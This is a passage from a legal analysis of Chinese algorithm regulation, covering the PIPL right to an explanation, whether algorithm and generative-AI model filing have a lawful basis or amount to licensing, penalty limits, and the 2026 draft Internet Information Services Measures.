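A person whose request for an explanation is rejected can sue under Article 50 of the PIPL, which also requires handlers to set up a convenient way for people to exercise their rights and to give reasons when they reject a request. If the misuse of personal information causes harm, Article 69 makes the handler pay compensation unless it can prove that it was not at fault.

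There is little evidence so far that these provisions have produced many explanations. The nearest example is a lawsuit in which a Nanjing lawyer asked the shopping platform Pinduoduo to disclose the algorithm behind its "bargain" promotion, in which users recruit friends to bring down a price. A news report that An cites describes an allegation of fraud and Pinduoduo's reply that its page could show only a limited number of digits. An dates the first-instance trial to 17 January 2022 but does not give the result, so the case shows only that someone has asked a court for disclosure of an algorithm.

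Courts have dealt with recommendation algorithms in other kinds of disputes. When the video company iQIYI sued ByteDance in Beijing in 2018, the court held that a platform that recommends content as well as storing it has a higher duty of care over infringements by its users. Wang Menglu calls this the first infringement case about a short-video platform's recommendation algorithm. The two companies were disputing liability for content, and the case did not involve a user's right to an explanation.

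Wen and Zhu report that successful consumer claims over personalised pricing are extremely rare. Part of the difficulty is evidence, because the platform holds the data and the customer usually sees only one price. Article 69 makes it easier to establish fault, but the customer must still show that the platform treated her differently. An explanation would help, but the right to one applies only to decisions with a major influence, and an overcharge of a few yuan for a taxi may not qualify.

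Wang Xixin knows of no case in which a citizen has sued the state over an automated administrative decision. In 2022, local authorities in Henan restricted the movement of people planning to protest over a banking scandal by turning their Covid health codes red. A few low-ranking officials were demoted after a public outcry.

Liu and Zhao (2024), two members of a Shanghai district court, argue in *算法解释规则的司法续造与审查* that the PIPL's right to an explanation is vague and lacks specific rules for applying it, so courts have no consistent way to review explanations. They propose that a court should examine whether the decision had a major influence, whether the explanation was lawful and reasonable in content, whether it was detailed enough for the situation, and what ordinary civil liability follows. Their proposal does not bind any court.

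An proposes a set procedure with more flexible rules on what the company must explain, as in Chinese company law when shareholders ask to inspect the accounts. The company would have to answer within a set time. It could decline to explain how the whole model works if it gave reasons, but in principle it could not refuse to tell someone why they received a particular result. If the two sides still disagreed, a court would decide. An thinks the Supreme People's Court or a ministry could add such rules without changing the PIPL, and this seems more promising than waiting for enough lawsuits to settle the matter.

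A national standard fills part of the gap. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, issued security requirements for automated decision-making based on personal information, which took effect on 1 October 2025. According to MLex's *China sets security standards for automated decision-making using personal data* (2025), they cover algorithms, the generation of features (the variables that a model derives from personal data) and the decisions themselves. The standard sets special requirements for areas including education and employment, loan approvals and personalised recommendations, and for situations involving children, older people and workers.

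Unlike the filing duty, the standard thus applies to both the bank and the video app. Its attention to features may also be useful, since biased user tags can enter a system at that stage. But a technical standard does not have the force of law. Zhou, Meng and Li (2025) recommend in *Judicial Application of Technical Standards in Personal Information Protection Cases* that judges first identify the legal basis for a ruling and only then decide how a standard bears on it. On that approach, a rejected loan applicant could cite the standard as evidence that the bank's process was inadequate, but the claim would still have to rest on the PIPL.

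## Do the three laws authorise the filing duty itself?

None of the three laws mentions algorithm filing. If they authorise it, they do so through broader powers. The most promising is the CAC's power under Article 62 of the PIPL to coordinate the making of rules on personal information. That power does not cover every algorithm that companies must file, so the duty has a defensible but incomplete legal basis. The separate filing for generative AI models is harder to defend because it works much more like a licence.

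### The case against the duty

A departmental rule needs a higher legal basis for any new obligation it imposes. No article of the three laws deals with algorithm filing, so anyone defending the duty has to infer it from an article about something else.

This omission is unlikely to be an oversight, because when the legislature wanted companies to send information to a regulator, it wrote that into the statute. It did so in the DSL for risk assessments of important data, and Article 52 of the PIPL requires companies that handle large volumes of personal information to report who is in charge of protecting it. According to Liu, the Algorithm Provisions were the first legislation to establish algorithm filing. The CAC and eight other bodies had called for a filing system in a September 2021 policy document, but such a document ranks below a departmental rule and cannot be its legal basis.

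Many other filing duties have the same weakness. Wang Youhai (2023), a doctoral student in law, reports in *行政备案的实践类型与法治化路径* that laws and administrative regulations set only about 22% of the filing duties that central government bodies administer, while departmental rules set about three fifths. In Shanghai, fewer than a tenth of the filings in local legislation had a direct basis in a higher norm. The State Council is therefore unlikely to single out algorithm filing for annulment. But filing duties with this weakness can still be unlawful even though they are common, and Wang treats these figures as evidence of a defect.

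### Where the CAC could find the power

Article 62 of the PIPL puts the CAC in charge of coordinating other departments' work under that law. That work includes drawing up specific rules and standards on personal information, and specialised rules and standards for new technologies such as facial recognition and AI. Article 62 is a better basis than Article 20 of the amended CSL because it names the CAC, expressly concerns rulemaking and was in force when the agencies issued the Algorithm Provisions.

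The CAC has since created another filing duty. Its 2025 measures on facial recognition require a company that stores the face data of 100,000 people to file with the authorities within 30 working days, although the PIPL contains no such requirement. The CAC evidently thinks that a power to make detailed rules includes a power to require filings.

Even on that view, Article 62 covers only the protection of personal information. It could reasonably support a duty to report how a video app profiles its viewers, but not a register that includes a search engine that has no information about the person searching. A defender of the duty might reply that Article 62 covers most of it in practice, because most filed algorithms outside deep synthesis recommend content to individuals. However, the filing article does not distinguish algorithms that use personal data from those that don't, and a reviewer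 would have to rewrite it to save only the part that concerns personal data.

The general supervisory powers in the CSL and the DSL are wider in scope. Filing differs from the CSL's existing duty to cooperate with inspections, although the CAC could present it as a mild way of preparing for them. A company cooperates when an inspector turns up, whereas filing requires it to report unprompted and keep the report current. If a coordinating role were enough to authorise filing, the CAC could demand regular reports on almost anything online.

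The State Council also issued a notice in August 2014 that authorised the CAC to manage internet content nationwide and enforce the rules on it. It is debatable whether a notice counts as a State Council decision or order, and this one is as general as the CSL.

The Internet Information Services Measures are the remaining candidate, and they do provide for filing. Since 2000, Article 4 has required commercial internet services to obtain a licence and non-commercial ones to file. Under Article 8, a non-commercial service gives the telecoms regulator details such as who runs it, its web address and what it offers. These details concern the website, not its algorithms.

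The Measures, as the State Council issued them in 2000, also required anyone opening an electronic bulletin board to make a special application or filing. This requirement resembles the public-opinion test because it singled out services on which the public could speak. It helps the CAC's case by showing that filing is an accepted tool for supervising such services. But the State Council expressly required that extra filing, and nothing in the articles on filing lets a department create others.

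### Why it matters whether filing is a licence

All of these defences assume that filing is only a duty to report. If it is an administrative licence, a general power is not enough to authorise it. Article 2 of the Administrative Licensing Law defines a licence as permission to engage in a specific activity, which an agency grants after examining an application. Under Articles 14 to 17, laws, administrative regulations, State Council decisions and, within limits, local legislation can create licences. A departmental rule may only add detail to a licence that a higher norm has already created.

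Courts have enforced this limit. In the Supreme People's Court's Guiding Case 5, the salt authority in Suzhou had punished a company for moving industrial salt without a transport permit. A provincial government rule required the permit, but no law or administrative regulation did, so the court declined to apply the rule and annulled the penalty. The case was about a local rule, but a company fined over a departmental rule that created a licence could make the same argument.

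### Four views of what filing is

Liu sorts Chinese scholarship into four positions. Most of the works behind these positions deal with filing in general, from homeowners' committees to product standards, so the application to algorithms is largely Liu's own.

On the licence view, which Liu connects with Zhang Bo's 2017 work on "licence-type filing", a product may not enter the market until its provider has filed. The Algorithm Provisions do not fit this view, because a provider files within 10 working days *after* launch and so does not need a filing number to begin. The authority must also accept complete papers, but this is weaker evidence against the licence view, because Article 34 of the Administrative Licensing Law also tells agencies to grant some licences on the spot if the papers are in order. The authorities can revoke a filing obtained with false materials, much as they would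 revoke a licence, which favours the licence view. Even then, the Provisions do not make it unlawful to run the service without a filing.

Chen Wenqu and Zheng Ning argued in 2009 that the filing of a homeowners' committee is an official confirmation, which shows outsiders that the state recognises the committee. Wang Youhai notes that courts often treat these filings, and fire-safety filings for completed buildings, as confirmations. An algorithm's filing number confirms much less, and gives the provider no new status that users or competitors have to respect.

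The view that filing is a notification fits the text best. Liu attributes it to Sun Qingbai (2020) and to Yue Ping and Miao Yue (2021), who wrote about algorithms. They hold that the company informs the regulator, which must accept documents that meet the requirements. Filing neither approves the algorithm nor relieves the company of liability for it. Liu objects that filing also serves to supervise companies and control risk. It does, but a notification can do the same, so the objection does not show that filing has a different legal nature.

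Liu prefers to call filing a factual act, meaning something an agency does without intending to change anyone's legal rights, such as putting documents in an archive. Zhu Zuixin and Liu Yunfu took this position in a 2012 book on filing, as did Xu Jingbo in 2015. It describes the CAC's side of the process quite well, but not the company's, because a company can be fined for failing to file. Liu treats the penalties as a separate matter, and later recommends strict review and firm approval before launch, which would turn filing into a licence by Liu's own account of licensing.

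Liu does not assign the best-known articles on algorithm filing to any of these camps. The paper cites Zhang Jiyu (2023) for classing algorithm filing as a form of administrative filing, and Xu Ke and Liu Chang (2022) on the overlap between companies that develop algorithms and those that provide them.

Wang Youhai argues that filing is an administrative act with legal effects, not a factual act, because it obliges companies to report and to keep meeting the requirements. A licence lifts a general ban on an activity, whereas a filing requires someone to act but bans nothing. Wang sorts filings by when they take place and how closely officials examine them. Algorithm filing falls in the mildest category because it comes after launch and officials only check the papers. Wang still concludes that only laws or regulations may create even this kind of filing, because the duty to report is compulsory.

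Wang Kewen, whom Wang Youhai cites, argues instead that departmental rules may create filing duties because these do not directly affect substantive rights. The wording of the Legislation Law favours Wang Youhai's view, since it forbids departments to increase "obligations" and makes no exception for procedural ones. The dispute also arises partly because "filing" can mean either the company's duty to submit papers or the agency's act of recording them. The legislative limit applies to the company's duty, so the CAC gains little from showing that its act of recording is merely factual.

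### Generative AI: a filing that works like a licence

The CAC's separate filing for generative AI models is a harder case. According to the Guangzhou bureau's guide, a company first obtains a form from the provincial CAC office. It then prepares a security assessment report, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions, and supplies test accounts, some with its extra content filters and some without.

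Provincial officials review the papers and test the model. If it fails, the company must correct the papers or adjust what the model can do, then resubmit. If it passes, the national CAC reviews the papers and the technology again, and issues a number only if the model passes this second review. Services that call a model already on the list can use a lighter registration that requires no security assessment report.

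This procedure has an application, an examination and a decision that can be a refusal. If a company must also wait for its number before launching, the procedure has every element of a licence. The bureau calls it "launch filing" (*shangxian beian*), which suggests that the company must wait. Wang Youhai argues that the state should abolish filings of this type or lawfully convert them into licences, and cites a 2016 State Council document on fair competition that bars approvals and advance filings with no basis in laws or regulations.

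The generative AI measures do not clearly create such a system. Article 6 of the April 2023 draft required companies to apply to the CAC for a security assessment before offering a product to the public. The final Article 17 dropped the application and the word "before". It requires an assessment under "relevant State regulations" and the algorithm filing already described. Cai Peng (2023), a lawyer, compared the two versions in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》对比稿* and found the final duties more restrained. In practice, officials kept much of the advance review that the agencies had removed from the text.

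The CAC can answer that it is only carrying out the security assessment in Article 17, and that no article expressly forbids a company from launching without a filing number. But the 2018 assessment rules start with a self-assessment by the provider, which is quite different from two rounds of official testing. Article 23 of the measures also undermines any claim that the measures can support a licence, because it refers only to licences required by "laws and administrative regulations".

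Businesses may already treat these requirements as permission to operate. Xie and Zhao (2023) report in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services on 31 July 2023, telling developers that they lacked the licences needed in China. This is weak evidence about filing, since the only licence the store named comes from the industry ministry, not the CAC.

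One way to remove the problem is to limit what officials may examine. *生成式人工智能算法备案的现状检视与路向探索*, an article in a University of Electronic Science and Technology of China journal, argues that the authority's duty should be to receive the materials and review them procedurally. That would bring model filing closer to algorithm filing, but regulators could no longer test a model before the public uses it, which is probably their main reason for having the procedure.

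### What a company risks

Article 33 of the Provisions sets the same fine, 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, for serious cases of filing with false materials as for failing to file. Where no law or administrative regulation exists, Article 13 of the Administrative Punishment Law lets departmental rules create warnings, public criticism and fines up to a limit set by the State Council.

That limit explains the figures. A State Council notice dated 15 November 2021 capped such fines at 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 for violations that harm life, health or financial security. Higher fines need the State Council's approval. The CAC approved the Algorithm Provisions the next day, with a maximum fine of 100,000 yuan. The draft's maximum of 30,000 had matched the highest fine available under the previous cap, set in 1996. The agencies apparently wanted the largest fine they could impose without the State Council's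 approval.

Two details may still exceed their powers. The notice also forbids departmental rules from setting a higher fine than laws or regulations set for similar violations. The Internet Information Services Measures, as issued in 2000, cap the fine for a website that does not display its licence or filing number at 50,000 yuan, half the maximum for not displaying an algorithm filing number. The suspension of information updates, which would harm a large news app far more than the fine, is also open to doubt, because a departmental rule cannot create it if it counts as a punishment restricting business.

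Article 66 of the PIPL allows much heavier penalties for mishandling personal information:

| Violation | Maximum fine for the company |
|---|---|
| Failing to file an algorithm, or filing with false materials | 100,000 yuan |
| Breaching the PIPL and refusing to correct it | 1 million yuan |
| Breaching the PIPL in a serious case | 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover |

In serious cases under the PIPL, the authorities can also confiscate unlawful income, suspend the business and fine the managers responsible up to 1 million yuan each.

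Sometimes one act breaches both sets of rules. A video app that personalises its feed and offers neither a non-personalised option nor an easy way to refuse violates both Article 24 of the PIPL and Article 17 of the Provisions. Penalties in higher norms take precedence over those in the Provisions, so the PIPL's penalties apply. Article 29 of the Administrative Punishment Law leads to the same result, because it bars authorities from fining the same act twice and requires them to use the higher fine where several norms prescribe one.

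Failing to file is different, because the PIPL contains no duty to file an algorithm. A company that only fails to file risks a fine of at most 100,000 yuan, whatever its size. If it also collects data unlawfully, it has committed two acts and can receive two fines. *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行* (Jin Xin, 2026) describes a case that did not depend on any filing, in which a Beijing company's app secretly collected information about which other apps people installed and removed. The regulator found breaches of both the CSL and the PIPL, ordered the company to correct them, and warned and fined it.

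### The draft revision of the Internet Information Services Measures

The State Council could settle most of the doubt by putting the filing duty into an administrative regulation. It could do so in the revision of the Internet Information Services Measures, on which the CAC held a second public consultation from 3 July to 2 August 2026. The draft would expand the Measures from 27 articles to 94 (MLex, *China proposes unified internet rules covering AI, platforms, content services*, 2026) and add a section on "intelligent information services", meaning internet services that use AI.

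The draft regulation itself expressly creates other approval and filing duties. Article 8 would require every internet information service to obtain approval from the telecoms regulator before operating. Article 15 provides for the filing of IP addresses, and Article 16 would require services to file with the police within 30 days of going online and display the filing number.

The published summaries of the new section do not mention algorithm filing, so the section may not cover it, though a summary can leave out a single article. The business news outlet Yicai lists a ban on forcing people to use intelligent services, protection for platform workers and measures against major AI risks. 央视新闻's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), a report by the state broadcaster, adds that providers may not use unlawful information as user tags or manipulate search results to disrupt public opinion. These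 provisions would move parts of the Algorithm Provisions into higher-ranking legislation.

The broadcaster reports one change relevant to model filing, which would require services that meet the public-opinion test to carry out a security assessment under relevant State regulations. If the State Council adopts that wording, the assessment will have a basis in an administrative regulation for the first time. The wording would still not clearly authorise officials to keep a model off the market until it passes their tests. An administrative regulation can create a licence, but doing so expressly would be much safer.

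A future AI law could also provide the missing legal basis. China's planning agency said on 31 July 2026 that it would speed up work on one, according to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a newsletter from a national engineering research centre. Scholars proposed a possible model in March 2024. Its Article 53, which Liu quotes, would require providers of "key AI" to file within 7 working days of learning that the authorities had designated them as such. The regulator would then have 30 working days to record the filing or ask for more material.
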